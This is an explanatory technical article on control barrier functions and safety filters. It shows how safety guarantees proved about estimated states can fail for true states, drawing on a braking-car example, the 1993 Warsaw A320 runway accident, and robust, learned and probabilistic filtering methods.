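# Safety guarantees about estimated states as proxies for guarantees about the world

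## What a safety certificate says and which state it describes

A safety certificate is a mathematical function and a proof about it that together show a controlled machine will stay out of the conditions its designers count as failures. Control engineers construct certificates for cars, aircraft and robots, and some AI researchers hope to provide similar guarantees for much more general systems. Every such proof is about the system's state, which is the set of quantities that determine what the system can do next, such as position, speed and heading. The machine never has the true values of these quantities, so its software estimates them from sensor readings, and the machine chooses its actions based on the estimate.

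The true state, meaning the actual condition of the system and its surroundings, is usually written x, and its estimate is written x̂. The difference between them is the estimation error. A proof about x can look almost identical to a proof about x̂, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

### A certificate for a braking car

Consider a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer around it. Two numbers describe its state: the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The brakes can slow the car at up to a metres per second squared, so an emergency stop from speed v uses up v²/(2a) metres of road. Subtract that from the distance available:

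h = d − v²/(2a)

Here h is the length of road left after an emergency stop. At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a = 8 m/s², stopping takes 25 m. If the obstacle is 40 m away, h is 15 m and the car can stop in time. At 10 m, h is −15 m, and braking can no longer prevent a crash even though the car has not hit anything yet.

Because of cases like that one, control theorists distinguish states where nothing has gone wrong yet from states where the system can also avoid going wrong later. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call the larger collection the constraint set. For the car, it is every state with d at or above zero. A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system can stay within. From any state in the safe set, some choice of control inputs keeps the system in that set for as long as the guarantee is meant to last. A safety certificate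 is a continuous function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on such a safe set.

Checking that definition directly would require searching through every possible sequence of inputs. For guarantees without a time limit, a theorem of Nagumo's makes that search unnecessary. If h is smooth and its slope does not vanish at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, it is enough to check that at every point on that edge some available input makes the rate of change of h zero or positive. For the car, let u be the acceleration, which is negative under braking and can go no lower than −a. The rate of change of h is then −v(1 + u/a). Full braking, u = −a, makes this rate exactly zero because the car uses up distance just as fast as its stopping distance shrinks, so h is a certificate.

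The edge test alone would permit a controller that charges at the boundary and slams on the brakes when it arrives. A control barrier function adds a speed limit on the approach. In the definition that Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use, the controller may choose any input for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

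where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Take the simplest choice, in which h may fall each second by no more than its current size. With 15 m left over, h may fall at 15 m/s; with 3 m left over, at 3 m/s; with nothing left over, it may not fall at all. The theorem behind the method is short. If h is a control barrier function, then any suitably smooth controller whose action meets the inequality at every state in the safe set keeps the system in the safe set.

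Engineers usually let an ordinary controller or a human propose actions, and use the certificate in a safety filter that can override them. Wang and colleagues' tutorial divides a filter into a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that is known to preserve it, and a rule for when to intervene. One rule is to switch to the fallback only at the edge of the safe set. In principle this interferes as little as possible, but it can produce jerky motion when the ordinary controller keeps pushing the system towards the edge. The filter that Dean and colleagues describe gives smoother corrections by solving a small optimisation problem at each step and applying the permitted action nearest to the proposed one.

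### One control cycle, with a radar that reads long

None of these definitions involves a sensor. The certificate is a function of x, the theorem is about x, and Wang and colleagues have the filter evaluate the certificate "at the current state". In a running car, the true state produces a sensor reading, such as a radar echo or a camera image, which Dean and colleagues write as y = p(x). Software converts the reading into an estimate, x̂ = x + e(x), where the error e is not known exactly and may vary with the state. The filter computes h(x̂), tests the proposed action against the inequality, and sends either that action or a corrected one to the brakes. The car then moves from its true state x, and the cycle repeats with a new reading.

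Suppose the car's speed is 20 m/s and is measured perfectly, but the estimated distance is 28 m. The filter computes h = 28 − 25 = 3, so the car passes the check. If the true distance is 24 m, the true h is −1, and the car is already outside the safe set. Even with full braking from that instant, it would hit the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 24) = 4 m/s.

Four metres per second is the best case, because a filter that computes h = 3 has no reason to demand full braking. Let the radar read 4 m long all the way in, let h fall each second by at most its own size, and let the driver brake no harder than the filter insists. The required braking starts at 6.8 m/s² and rises to about 7.4. The stop then runs like this:

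| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Estimated distance (m) | h at the estimate (m) | True distance (m) | True h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 3.0 | 24.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 1.8 | 14.9 | −2.2 |
| 1.0 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 7.5 | −2.9 |
| 1.5 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| 1.74 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

The car hits the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s. A switching filter, which brakes fully only when its computed h reaches zero, starts braking with 21 m of real road left and hits the obstacle at 8 m/s.

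The computed h, in the fourth column, is positive throughout and falls no faster than the inequality permits. An engineer who read only the filter's log would see no violation, and would see a margin of half a metre at the moment of impact. The crash does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the action satisfies the inequality at the true state. In this run the action satisfied it only at the estimate. Starting further back would not help. If the radar had been reading 4 m too long from a hundred metres out, the true h would have crossed zero while the computed h was still 4.

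Dean and colleagues point out that much of the work on control barrier functions assumes the controller has perfect access to the state. This is a reasonable simplification in a paper about how to construct certificates, but anyone claiming that a particular car will not hit things has to defend it.

### Domain assumptions, specifications and requirements

Software engineers encountered the same gap when trying to define what it means for a program to do what its customer wants. In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson (1997) separates the machine, which developers build, from the environment, the part of the world where people will judge the results. The two meet only in what Jackson calls shared phenomena, such as sensor signals, switch settings and key presses. The customer usually cares about something beyond these phenomena, such as where a lift car stops, which is connected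 to the machine only through chains of cause and effect in the environment.

This gives three kinds of statement. A requirement R is a condition on the environment that the customer wants to be true. A specification S is a condition on the shared phenomena alone, so that a programmer can meet it without knowing anything else about the world. An environment assertion E describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), also use the name domain assumption for a statement of this last kind, as the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* records. The engineer has to show that

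E, S ⊢ R

which reads: from the domain assumptions and the specification together, the requirement follows. Jackson insists that this is a deduction with nothing left over. If the argument needs a further fact about the world, that fact belongs in E, in writing.

Jackson's lift shows how much depends on E. A sensor at each floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it. If the machine cuts the motor while the car is rising, the car coasts another 8 inches. A machine that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore stops the car 0.25 inch below the floor, which most passengers will not notice. If worn winding gear increases the coasting distance to 10 inches, the car stops 1.75 inches too high, even though the program still meets its specification.

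For the car with the radar, R is the condition that d never falls below zero while the car is moving. S is the condition that, for any estimate it receives, the filter sends the brakes a command that satisfies the inequality at that estimate. The proof of the control barrier function also needs at least the domain assumptions that the road and tyres allow 8 m/s² of braking, that the obstacle stays where it is, and that x̂ equals x. In the 24-metre case, the last assumption is false, but S still holds. The proof needs some assumption relating x̂ to x, but engineers can use a weaker one, such as a limit on the difference between them, if they add a margin to compensate.

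Some domain assumptions deserve more trust than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties, which hold because of natural law, from domain hypotheses, which people rely on without expecting them to hold in every case. For example, it is a domain property that a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². It is a domain hypothesis that the radar is right, or that the road has enough grip to brake at that rate.

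Van Lamsweerde's own example is an automatic handbrake that must release when engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver then wants to pull away. Van Lamsweerde notes in the same paper that engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. The handbrake would therefore release whenever someone turned on the air conditioner. This would happen even if the controller measured engine speed perfectly, because the error is in inferring the driver's intention from engine speed.

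### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

An Airbus A320 landing in the rain is the standard example of a domain assumption that failed in service. To help it stop on a runway, an airliner has spoilers, which are wing panels that rise to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both would be dangerous in flight, so the A320's designers locked them until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor detects this directly, so the software inferred it. The spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers of both main landing-gear legs were compressed, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots. The reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed. Compressing one leg took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The wheel brakes had a separate test based on wheel speed, and the crew could not override the lock on the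 spoilers and reversers.

Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt approached Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. Controllers had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew added about 20 knots to the landing speed, as their manual instructed. A strong tailwind further increased the aircraft's ground speed. According to the investigators' account, reproduced in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the right main gear touched down 770 m past the start of the runway and the left one nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only after the left gear touched down, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the 2,800 m runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 m beyond it. One pilot and one passenger died.

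So for nine seconds and some 755 m of runway an aircraft with wheels on the ground counted, for the purposes of its braking logic, as flying. The aeronautical engineer Clive Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled why. At 149 knots, roughly the speed at which the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying an estimated 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear: enough to compress one leg and too little for two. The light load on the tyres, their wear and the standing water also made them aquaplane, and aquaplaning wheels do not spin up. The spoiler logic had two routes to "on the ground", apparently so that one could cover for the other, and the same excess of lift helped to close both. (Leyman describes the wheel-speed route a little differently from the accident report, as needing only one main wheel on the ground. The explanation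 works either way.)

In Leyman's model, the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop. Removing only the delay reduces that to 2,745 m, just inside the runway. Leyman's text gives 2,510 m, but the accompanying table shows that this figure also removes the aquaplaning. The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the braking logic limited what the crew could do. Leyman lists the speed, the water, the worn tyres and the logic all as causes and sees little point in choosing among them. Warsaw is therefore a good example of software meeting its specification while a requirement fails, though not of software causing a crash on its own.

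Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, reads the accident this way, using Michael Jackson's scheme. In his account, the developers wrote the critical property in terms of wheel pulses, a signal close to the software, when what mattered was whether the aircraft was on the ground. If they had written down the second property, someone might have examined the assumption that the two were equivalent. Daniel Jackson says that this account is simplified. The reversers at Warsaw actually required compressed shock absorbers, and wheel speed could unlock only the spoilers. His point about equivalence still holds, and it becomes more precise when the two directions are separated. It was true throughout that if both legs were compressed, the aircraft was on the ground, and this protects against reverse thrust in the air. Stopping on the runway depended on the converse, that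 if the aircraft was on the ground, both legs were compressed, which was false for nine seconds. The interlock would therefore have passed a check against only the hazard it was built to prevent.

Leyman also quantifies the assumption that failed, calculating that the logic works for approaches up to 23 knots above the normal speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 knots above normal, which left 3 knots to cover gusts in winds that might reach 30 knots. Leyman thought this margin was too small. Airbus's own manual allowed 15 knots, leaving 8.

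### What the example leaves open

If someone can show that the car's radar never overestimates distance by more than 4 m, the filter can require an extra 4 m of distance, which prevents the crash in the table. The guarantee then depends on that bound always holding, and someone has to establish it for the radar, or for a neural network reading camera images, in weather that nobody has tested.

A bound on the error in d does not guarantee safety if safety also depends on something other than d and v. On ice the same brakes might manage only 2 m/s², so stopping from 20 m/s would take 100 m, and even a perfect distance reading would not reveal this. Dean and colleagues assume that the estimate can include everything safety depends on, since in their setting an ideal observer can recover the whole state from any single sensor reading. Michael Jackson describes a lift for which this is impossible.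 The customer wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early, but buttons and floor sensors do not identify passengers, so no program can meet the requirement without extra equipment.

The controller can also contribute to the 4 m error, which the table treats as independent of the car's choices. A car that chooses the lane with the most estimated room ahead will tend to end up in lanes where the radar overestimates that room. Jackson remarks that running a system can change its environment, notoriously traffic patterns and human habits, in ways that are hard to predict, so that assertions that looked sound at the design stage turn out false. Whether a controller's choices make its own estimates worse is harder to determine than the size of an error or the contents of a state, because the answer depends on what the controller is trying to achieve.

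## Turning a bound on estimation error into a safety margin

An extra 4 m of road makes up for a radar's 4 m overestimate of distance only if a guarantee about the true state still holds, in weaker form, when an estimate replaces the true state. Control engineers found in the 1970s that some guarantees are lost entirely in this substitution.

When engineers knew a system's full state, they typically controlled it with a linear-quadratic regulator, which chooses control inputs by minimising a weighted sum of state errors and control effort. This regulator has proven robustness margins: the system will still settle even if the actuators differ by a factor of two from what the designer assumed. When engineers had only noisy measurements, they gave the regulator an estimate from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the state from a model and corrects the prediction with each new measurement.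 *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination, called an LQG regulator, has no guaranteed margins.

The proof is one small example, with two state variables, one input and one measured output. Let the actuator be m times as strong as the designer assumed. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df)

where d grows with the random disturbance that the designer allows for and f grows with the weight on state errors. With both settings at 1, df is about 18, and an actuator 6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. With both at 100, an excess of 0.7% is enough.

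A regulator that works from the true state measures the effect of an over-strong actuator in its next reading and responds to it. A Kalman filter instead predicts the last command's effect from the assumed actuator strength, and the next measurement only partly corrects that prediction. In the designer's model, the estimation error does not depend on the control input. When the assumed strength is wrong, however, each command adds to the error and the error distorts the next command, which can destabilize the system. Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design.

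Doyle's result is about stability, not safe sets, but Agrawal and Panagou (2022) give a similar warning about safety in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*. If engineers design the estimator and controller separately, the system may be unsafe even without disturbances. A safety margin for estimation error therefore needs its own proof.

### From an error bound to metres of road

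Suppose someone has established that the estimation error never exceeds ε. Suppose also that h changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. Mathematicians call such an L a Lipschitz constant of h. Then h(x) and h(x̂) differ by at most Lε, so

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − Lε

If the filter computes a value of at least Lε, the true state is in the safe set. The argument does not depend on what caused the error.

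For the braking car, take errors of up to 2 m in distance and 1 m/s in speed. A distance error changes h by the same number of metres. A speed error has a larger effect because stopping distance grows with the square of speed: the car needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s and 27.6 m from 21 m/s. In the worst case the radar reads 2 m long, the speed reading is 1 m/s low, and the true h is 4.6 m below the computed one. An estimate of 28 m at 20 m/s, which passed the earlier check with h = 3, now fails it. (The radar in that run was 4 m out, which is more than the new bound allows. The margin covers it only because the speed reading was exact.)

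The margin depends on how carefully the engineer calculates it. Combining the two errors into a single ε of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, and multiplying by the steepest slope of h between 20 and 21 m/s gives a margin of 6.3 m instead of 4.6 m. Using one value of L for all speeds up to 40 m/s gives 11.4 m, even when the car is moving very slowly.

Only errors in one direction threaten safety here, since a radar that underestimates the distance just makes the car stop early. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves safety using a one-sided error bound. The method estimates the combinations of state variables that the filter's inequality needs and bounds the error in each one separately. The bound is tight at each moment, meaning that some possible starting error would lead to an error equal to the bound.

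### Choosing an action when the state is uncertain

The inequality above shows whether the car is still in the safe set. The filter also has to choose an action that satisfies the barrier condition at the true state, but it has only an estimate of that state. Dean and colleagues solve this problem with what they call a measurement-robust control barrier function.

They begin by splitting the rate of change of h into two parts. The drift is what h would do with no control input, and the control effect is a coefficient multiplied by the input u. The ordinary condition is then

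drift(x) + effect(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The filter can evaluate these terms only at x̂. If each has a Lipschitz constant, the drift can be wrong by at most L₁ε and α(h) by at most L₃ε. The effect coefficient can be wrong by L₂ε, and this error is then multiplied by the size of the input, ‖u‖. Subtracting all three gives the robust condition:

drift(x̂) + effect(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) − (L₁ + L₃)ε − L₂ε‖u‖ ≥ 0

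An action that meets this condition also meets the ordinary condition at every state within ε of the estimate. The true state is one of those states, so the original theorem applies.

The last correction grows with the input because an error in the estimated state also makes the effect of the filter's own action uncertain. In the car example, braking at b m/s² raises the rate of change of h by vb/8. If the estimate of v may be off by 1 m/s, the calculated increase may be off by 0.25 m/s under gentle braking of 2 m/s² and by 1 m/s under full braking of 8 m/s².

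The table below compares three conditions for the car at an estimated 20 m/s, with the same α as before. Distance and speed have separate error bounds, which makes the robust condition less conservative than a single ε would.

| Condition the filter checks | Braking required at an estimated 28 m (m/s²) | Shortest estimated distance at which full braking passes (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary condition, at the estimate only | 6.8 | 25.0 |
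| Ordinary condition, at every state within the error bounds | 8.6 | 29.6 |
| Measurement-robust condition | 9.5 | 31.6 |

At 28 m, both of the safer conditions require more than the car's 8 m/s² of braking. The measurement-robust condition also requires 2 m more distance than necessary, because it takes the worst case for each term separately. Under full braking, a car going faster than estimated uses up road faster, but its stopping distance also shrinks faster. These two effects cancel, yet the formula subtracts a correction for both.

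The ‖u‖ term in the robust condition makes the filter's search for the nearest permitted action a second-order cone program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Sometimes no action satisfies the condition, so engineers often add a slack variable, which lets an action violate the condition at a heavy penalty. The software then always returns an action, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this action may not enforce safety. Their proof that the controller is smooth enough for the safety theorem to apply covers only the version with slack.

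Dean and colleagues also calculate how large an error a given h can tolerate. At each state, either the control effect must be strong enough that the error cannot cancel it, or the drift must be safe by itself, with a margin. For the car at 20 m/s, the formula allows an error of almost 10 m or 10 m/s. This is far too large for a real car, because the formula assumes unlimited braking force.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems with limited actuators. Its filter starts from the current estimate and simulates a backup controller, such as one that brakes hard, until the predicted state reaches a small set where that controller has already been shown to keep the system safe. The filter surrounds the predicted path with an envelope wide enough to contain the path of the true state, and requires the whole envelope to be safe.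 The backup action is always within the actuators' limits, so the filter always has a safe action available. The proof assumes bounded sensor noise, an estimator with a known error bound and an exact model of the dynamics. Doyle's 6% actuator error would violate the assumption of an exact model.

### Two experiments on a Segway

Dean and colleagues tested their robust filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot. Safety meant keeping a combination of pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the pitch angle, the robot left the safe set under a standard filter but stayed in it under the robust filter when started from the same state.

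The next test replaced the artificial error with learned perception. A virtual camera produced 15 images a second, and a regression model trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and pitch from them. The robust filter allowed for errors of up to 0.2. The standard filter again failed, with a largest error of 0.183, and the robust filter again succeeded, with a largest error of 0.201. Because that error slightly exceeded the assumed bound, the theorem did not, strictly speaking, cover the successful run. The Lipschitz constants came from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, a method that can underestimate the true constant but never overestimate it.

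Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, applied the idea to a physical Segway and combined it with a backup controller. The robot drove at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from its start, in front of a wall of boxes, and estimated its position with an onboard camera. A motion-capture system recorded its actual position. The experimenters chose ε = 0.4 m from that data.

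With the standard filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line while the robot crossed it after 6.7 seconds. In a simulation where the estimate was always 0.4 m short, the robot crossed after 3 seconds. The robust filter kept both the estimate and the robot behind the line in each case, solving its optimisation problem 250 times a second. The experiment shows that the method can run on real hardware and correct an error of the expected size. It gives little evidence about whether 0.4 m would still be a valid bound in another room, because that number came from recordings of the same setup.

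### Error bounds that change over time

Dean and colleagues' method requires that a single sensor reading be enough to work out the state. Agrawal and Panagou object that in many safety-critical systems it is not. For example, a camera frame may give a drone's position but not its velocity. Engineers recover the missing quantities with an observer, such as a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the system alongside the real one and corrects it with measurements as they arrive.

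An observer's error bound usually changes with time. It begins at some M(0), which reflects how little anyone knows at the start, and shrinks towards a floor that the noise and disturbances determine. In the first of their two methods, Agrawal and Panagou require

h(x̂) − L·M(t) ≥ 0

at all times. By the transfer inequality, this keeps the true state safe. The filter enforces the condition on the estimate, whose equations engineers know exactly because their own software computes it. For the car at 20 m/s, suppose that the error bounds start at 4 m and 2 m/s and settle to 1 m and 0.5 m/s. The margin then falls from about 9.3 m to about 2.3 m, whereas a fixed bound would have kept it at 9.3 m for the whole trip.

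If the error bound shrinks fast enough compared with the rate at which the system may approach the edge, the filter can apply the ordinary condition to the estimate without a margin term. The system must still start with the full margin, and the bound must keep shrinking towards zero, which cannot happen when noise is always present.

The second method handles observers that supply a set of possible states, which can have any shape, and looks for one action that is safe in all of those states. To do this efficiently, it requires each control input to push h in the same direction at every state in the set.

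In a test of this second method, a small quadrotor flew a figure of eight through a space with a physical barrier at 0.5 m. With the ordinary filter, the quadrotor slowed down as it approached the barrier but still hit it. With the new filter, it stayed clear. The theorem assumes that the set of possible states is certain to contain the true state, but the experiment used a 99.8% confidence region from a Kalman filter.

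The reasoning behind a margin can also be circular. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that engineers usually derive an observer's error bound by assuming that the state stays in a known bounded region. But the robust barrier function that is meant to keep the state in such a region needs the error bound first. The paper proposes a control law that keeps the state inside some larger region whatever the error bound turns out to be. Engineers can then compute the error bound for the larger region and use it to set the margin for the smaller, safe one. In two simulations, controllers without this step failed to guarantee safety.

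### What happens as the error grows

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several robust filters as the estimation error increases. Some subtract a correction from the condition at the estimate, as Dean and colleagues do. Others require one action that is safe at every possible state. The second approach has trouble with an obstacle straight ahead. If the vehicle might be slightly to the left or right of the obstacle's centre, no single steering direction suits every possible state. In a simple two-dimensional test, filters of this type went round the obstacle slowly or ran out of time. One of them also allowed collisions, in a setting that did not meet its assumptions.

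On a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, Rober and colleagues ran 1,000 flights per filter at each error level. At an error parameter of 0.10, which meant position errors of up to 10 cm in the simpler test, the robust filters had no collisions or other violations. At 0.30, the standard filter failed in 17.7% of flights, and three robust filters that correct at the estimate failed in 15.5%, 3.8% and 15.7%.

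These failures do not contradict the theorems behind the filters. Two of the three used settings that do not change with the size of the error. The third adjusts its settings, but above a certain error level it guarantees only that the vehicle stays in an enlarged version of the safe set. The filter that searched for a single action safe at every possible state had no violations, but 2% of its flights ran out of time. It also took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with about half a millisecond for the standard filter.

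Rober and colleagues propose two filters, and neither had a violation in these tests. The first uses the worst possible drift but evaluates the control effect only at the estimate, so an action can satisfy the filter's condition and still be unsafe. The action is guaranteed to be safe if a further calculation confirms that it is safe at every possible state. The second filter replaces the correction with a neural network's output. It was faster and interfered less, but it has no formal guarantee.

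The second filter also ran on a robot dog crossing a space with two obstacles. The dog's position estimate understated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the experimenters added a sideways error of 15 cm. The standard filter kept the dog clear of the obstacles in 7 of 10 trials, and the learned one did so in all 10. In some trials the dog hit the second obstacle because it was further along its path than estimated, even though the sideways error would have steered it away. An error that grows with distance travelled needs a bound that grows with it, as the bound in this experiment did.

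### Where the bound comes from when perception is learned

For a simple sensor, ε may come from a data sheet or a calibration test. For a model that estimates the state from camera images, someone has to argue that it will be accurate on images it has never processed. Dean and colleagues offer a bound of this form:

error at x ≤ Kγ + σ/√N(x)

Here N(x) is the number of training examples at states within distance γ of x, σ reflects the noise in the training labels, and K describes how smoothly states and images vary together. The first term accounts for the difference between x and its neighbours in the training data, and the second for label noise, which averages out as the number of neighbours grows.

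With the illustrative values K = 2, γ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, 25 nearby examples give an error bound of 0.2. A hundred give 0.15, and no number of examples at that spacing will bring it below 0.1. Reducing it further requires a smaller γ, which means collecting examples closer together. Dean and colleagues combine this formula with their limit on tolerable error to work out how many examples each part of the safe set needs. The parts where the filter can tolerate the least error need the most examples.

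Engineers can check the data density by counting, if they trust the recorded states, and can estimate σ by testing the instrument that produced the labels. Covering the state space is harder. The Segway's 800 images covered a grid over two quantities, position and pitch. The same spacing over four quantities would take 800², or 640,000, images.

No finite test can establish K, because measuring how fast the estimate changes between pairs of examples gives only a lower bound on K. The estimate may change faster between two examples that nobody compared. Engineers can calculate a Lipschitz constant that is certain to be large enough when they have a formula, as they do for h and for the dynamics in their model. Rober and colleagues note that verification software can also supply error bounds for some perception models. But K depends on how real scenes produce images, and nobody has a formula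 for that process.

The bound also assumes that the state determines the image. In the Segway simulation, the camera and the lamp never moved. If someone moved the lamp, the same position and pitch would produce a different image, and the model's error might jump. The bound would stay the same because N(x) counts nearby states rather than nearby images. The lemma behind the formula does count nearby images, and some methods use similar checks to adjust the margin during operation.

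That lemma holds with high probability only for any one image chosen in advance, and Dean and colleagues say that extending it to a whole region of states at once is not trivial. They also point out that machine learning research tends to study average error, while a safety proof needs a bound at every state. They chose the settings of their own perception model to minimise average error. A model that is badly wrong on one image in a thousand can have a very low average error, but at 15 images a second it will be badly wrong about once a minute.

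### Misjudged tyre grip

For each estimate used in braking the car, it is safer to be wrong in one direction than the other. An engineer who is unsure can assume that the obstacle is closer, the car faster and the brakes weaker, and the car will stop earlier. In other systems, an assumption that looks cautious can be as dangerous as an optimistic one.

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) studied a car driving round a track near the limit of its tyres' grip. The car counted as safe if its centre of gravity stayed between the edges of the track. Their certificate is a neural network that estimates the states from which the car can still avoid leaving the track. These states depend on the friction coefficient, which measures the available grip, so the safety filter needs a value for it. In simulation, they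 varied the true and assumed values independently between 0.52 and 1.32 and ran 30 trials for each of the 81 combinations.

When the assumed grip was correct, the car stayed on the track in every trial. Errors of about 0.10 in either direction were harmless. With a true grip of 0.92, assuming 0.20 too little led to violations in 40% of runs, and assuming 0.20 too much led to violations in 43%. Errors of 0.30 in either direction led to violations in roughly 90% of runs.

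When the assumed grip was too high, the filter treated unrecoverable states as recoverable and intervened too little. At the most optimistic setting it changed the driving command 60% of the time, compared with 92% at the most pessimistic one. When the assumed grip was too low, the filter intervened often, but Sahin and colleagues report that its conservative commands could take the car off the track. This is probably because steering has more effect on a grippy road than the filter predicts, and a car turning away from one edge of the track is turning towards the other. The L₂ε‖u‖ term in the measurement-robust condition covers the same kind of uncertainty, in which a larger corrective action carries a larger risk of error.

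On a slippery road, underestimating grip was still safer than overestimating it. When the true grip was 0.72, assuming 0.92 led to violations in 73% of runs, while assuming 0.52 led to violations in 17%. An engineer who knew only that the road was slippery would do well to assume low grip, but that would not guarantee safety.

Instead of relying on a single guess of the grip, a filter can use a range of values. Sahin and colleagues tested a version that takes the worst certificate value over a band of 10% either side of the assumed grip. It had no violations and was slightly slower, averaging 12.66 m/s against 13.07 on tracks that were not in the training data. However, the assumed grip was correct in those tests, so they do not show how well the band protects against a wrong one. Taking the worst value also does not guarantee that one steering command will work across the whole band, because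 a car may need one command to recover at low grip and a different one at high grip.

The team also tested the original filter on a full-size car, with a professional driver trying to leave the track. The surface had a grip of about 0.92, and the filter kept the car on the track with assumed grip values of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00. In simulation, the filter first failed at 0.72 and 1.12, but the team did not try either value on the real car.

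## Safety guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A fixed margin requires a bound that the estimation error never exceeds, and for many sensors no such bound is known. Engineers usually model sensor noise with a Gaussian distribution, which makes very large errors very unlikely but never impossible, so a margin that covered every possible error would be infinite. Engineers instead use a region that very probably contains the true state, as Agrawal and Panagou did with their quadrotor. The usefulness of the resulting guarantee depends on what the probability refers to.

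### Certificates over a belief

Besides an estimate, a Kalman filter computes a covariance, which describes how far the true state is likely to be from the estimate in each direction. Roboticists call the two together a belief. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, define the certificate on the belief instead of the state. For the braking car, if its speed is known exactly, the condition becomes

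h(x̂) − kσ ≥ 0

where σ is the standard deviation of the distance error and k depends on the acceptable risk: 1.64 for a 5% risk and 2.33 for 1%. At an estimated 28 m and 20 m/s, h is 3 m. If σ is 1.5 m, the car passes at a 5% risk, which requires 2.5 m, and fails at a 1% risk, which requires 3.5 m.

The safety filter then uses the Kalman filter's update equations to keep the belief inside a safe set of beliefs. The calculation is larger than for an estimate alone, because the belief for a system with n state variables has n(n + 3)/2 numbers, or 90 for a quadrotor with 12 variables. Each new measurement also makes the estimate jump by an amount not known in advance.

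### Measurement surprises as an adversary

Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, handle these jumps by assuming the worst case. They build on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between a controller that tries to keep the system away from failure and an adversary that uses disturbances to try to force it there. The value of a state is the smallest safety margin along the trajectory from that state when both sides play optimally. If the value is zero or negative, the adversary can force a failure. The standard version assumes that the controller knows the true state.

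In the new version, the state of the game is the belief. In a pursuit between two vehicles, for example, the state of the ordinary game consists of three numbers, two for relative position and one for relative heading. The covariance of the position estimate adds three more.

The adversary now also controls the innovation, which is the difference between a measurement and the value the estimator expected. Gaussian innovations have no upper limit, so Paudel and Borquez restrict each component e to

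|e| ≤ κ√S

where S is the variance that the estimator expects, combining its uncertainty about the state with the sensor noise, and κ is a number that the engineer chooses. Within this limit the adversary can pick the most harmful surprise at every moment, which real noise would rarely do. The unsafe region also grows by κ times the largest standard deviation of the position error, so it expands and shrinks with the uncertainty.

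A positive value means that the estimated position is more than κ standard deviations from the original unsafe region. If the errors are Gaussian and the covariance is correct, the true position in two dimensions is then outside that region with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−κ²/2)

The probability that an innovation stays within the limit is 86.5% for κ = 2 and 98.9% for κ = 3. The aim of the game is to keep the value positive over time, but a real innovation will sometimes exceed the limit and may then push the belief out of the certified set.

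Paudel and Borquez tested the method in three simulations: the pursuit, a quadrotor flying past an obstacle in wind, and a car that locates itself using a beacon whose signal gets noisier with distance. They ran 7,500 pursuits at each of three levels of initial uncertainty, and 2,000 runs per filter in the other tests. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision when κ = 3.

| Filter | Pursuit | Quadrotor | Car with beacon |
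|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4–31.4 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Ordinary reachability, at the estimate | 24.3–30.4 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| Same, with a fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 7.1–10.7 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Same, with a fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 4.1–7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief control barrier function | 3.8–7.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Estimation-aware reachability | 0.1–2.5 | 0 | 0 |

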